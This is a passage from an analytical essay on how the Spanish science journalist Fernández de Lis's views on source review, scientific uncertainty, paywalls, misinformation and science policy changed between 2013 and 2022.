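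Fernández de Lis's rule is stricter than the accepted practice described by Meneses-Fernández and Martín-Gutiérrez. They wrote that science journalists usually agree to send researchers the text if asked, so that errors can be removed, but keep control of everything else. Some outlets check facts without handing over the article. *The Washington Post*, *Discover* and *Nature* told Undark that they bar reporters from sharing drafts or quotes but encourage them to summarise the material for the source. STAT, a health news site, sometimes reads back quotes or shares short excerpts.

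Summaries would probably catch many factual errors and give scientists less opportunity to rewrite the prose. She did not say whether her reporters use them. In its early days, Materia openly corrected articles after publication, but some readers had already seen the mistakes.

### Uncertainty and risk

In her November 2021 speech, Fernández de Lis gave examples of questions people ask science journalists, such as whether the "delta plus" variant of the coronavirus would ruin Christmas, whether the palaeolithic diet would make them thinner, and whether the volcano would still be active in two weeks. She said that many people had come to treat science as a source of certainties, and that newspaper editors, too, wanted clear and forceful answers to complex, changing problems.

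She said that science reporters sometimes have to use conditional verbs in headlines, which journalists learn to avoid. Her team joked about having searched for synonyms for "doubt", "uncertainty" and "perplexity" during the pandemic. She concluded that a newsroom needs a strong specialist team that can explain why science never offers certainties.

In 2013 she wanted specialists mainly to protect readers from outside pressure, such as companies presenting product launches as scientific advances. In 2021 she also wanted them to resist pressure from inside the newspaper. An editor who wants a firm headline is more likely to listen to an experienced section head than to an intern.

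"Never" is too strong, because some findings are so well established that a reporter who treated them as open questions would mislead readers. People who deny climate change or the safety of vaccines already use scientists' caution to support their claims. A specialist also has to know when little doubt remains. She would probably agree, since in the same speech she called science the best way we have of getting to know the world.

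She also said that her team did not want to turn science into an idol, and that scientists themselves warn of its risks. Her example was a talk about the constant search for early tumours, which the oncologist Siddhartha Mukherjee had given at a conference in Chicago some years before. The search is meant to find cancer while doctors can still stop it. But the more often they test healthy people, and the smaller the growths they can detect, the more they will find, including some that would never have caused harm. Doctors cannot always tell which ones these are, so people may go through treatment they did not need, or spend years waiting for the next scan.

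She said that if the search continued without any other considerations, we would all become "perpetual patients", overwhelmed by a diagnosis that was bound to come. She thought journalists should report the glories of scientific knowledge, but also help people to understand how such a powerful tool changes them and to avoid its harmful effects.

Cancer screening is a good example because the test works and the doctors mean well, so a reporter who looked only for fraud or error would miss the story. But screening does save lives in some cancers, and a reporter writing about its harms has to say so.

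This was a change of emphasis from 2015, when she told the IAC that Materia wanted to convey how passionately scientists do their research. In 2013 she had written about the value of science to prosperity and democracy, and most of the risks she described came from bad information about science.

### Clicks, paywalls and misinformation

She has blamed the advertising market for bad science news since at least 2013. In her chapter she wrote that outlets were desperate for visitors to show to their few remaining advertisers, and so produced junk that hardly counted as science. Search engines made this worse by favouring the most visited sources over the most rigorous. In 2022 she told the European Science-Media Hub that competition for clicks had helped many newspapers survive the move online but filled the internet with catchy headlines with little substance.

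Her view of how to fund good journalism changed almost completely. In 2013, when anyone could republish Materia's articles for free, she called non-profit distribution the only way to provide quality knowledge. By 2021 she was saying that newspapers had taken too long to introduce paywalls, which she said would bring back quality and give them the stability to hire science reporters. She saw no alternative to subscriptions, and said that no journalism would be left if they failed. In 2022 she compared news subscriptions to those for music or video streaming, and said that only the public could cure bad journalism.

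She had good reasons to change her mind. Free distribution had given Materia a huge potential audience but a precarious income. She was also working for a newspaper that needed subscribers, so she was hardly neutral.

However, a paywall keeps reliable reporting from people who cannot or will not pay, while false stories remain free. The comparison with streaming does little to answer this objection, because a music subscription covers thousands of artists and a newspaper subscription covers only one newspaper. Her warning about citizens at the mercy of advances they cannot understand applies equally to people who cannot afford a subscription.

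She wanted to broaden the section's audience beyond older men, which she said would also require more young women in science. Paywalls may also make a broader audience harder to reach, because young people generally have less money and a newspaper that depends on subscriptions has good reason to please the readers who already pay. She did not discuss this conflict in either interview. A newspaper could reduce it by keeping important health stories free or charging students less, though neither would bring in much income.

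On attracting new readers, she stressed in 2013 that science demands some attention from the reader. In 2021 she said the difficulty falls on the reporter, who has to take the specialist language out of a study so that everyone can follow it. In 2022 she recommended trying to see an article as a lay reader would.

In both 2013 and 2022, she wanted to compete with false stories by publishing better ones. She told Mètode in 2013 that pseudoscience got into the media through the cracks, and that good science journalists had to fight every day to use the same cracks. By 2022 she had ruled out trying to quieten social media, and said journalism could best help by doing its own job as well as possible.

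This makes sense for a small desk, but people who believe in a false cure may never see the better article, especially if they have to pay for it. Materia's 2013 report on the supposed migraine cure suggests she made exceptions when large news outlets had spread the claim.

### Science policy

Fernández de Lis was most cautious about politics, at least in 2015. In one of the IAC's *Interviews “100xCiencia”*, she declined to judge national science policy, but immediately afterwards she criticised unstable funding and said the only way to change it was for political parties to make a national science strategy an essential part of their programmes.

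Fernández de Lis also praised the Severo Ochoa award, a government scheme for Spain's leading research centres, for making the centres better known and encouraging competition between them. When the interviewer asked what should happen next, she again said that it was not for a journalist to speculate.

She seems to have been willing to argue for general principles but not for particular measures. She would say that science needs stable money and a long-term plan, but she would not choose the plan, name a budget or tell the government what to do with its research centres. The distinction is not very clear, because calling Spain's funding unstable is already a judgement on its policy. But it allows a reporter to defend research without taking a party's side. Even her more outspoken article of 2018 left most of the specific proposals to the people she interviewed.

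She was less reserved about her own field. In the 2015 interview she called for firm institutional support for science news and outreach, especially in the public media. Public money creates few problems for outreach, which is meant to explain science, but news reporters may have to investigate the institutions that support them. She did not say how they would keep their independence.
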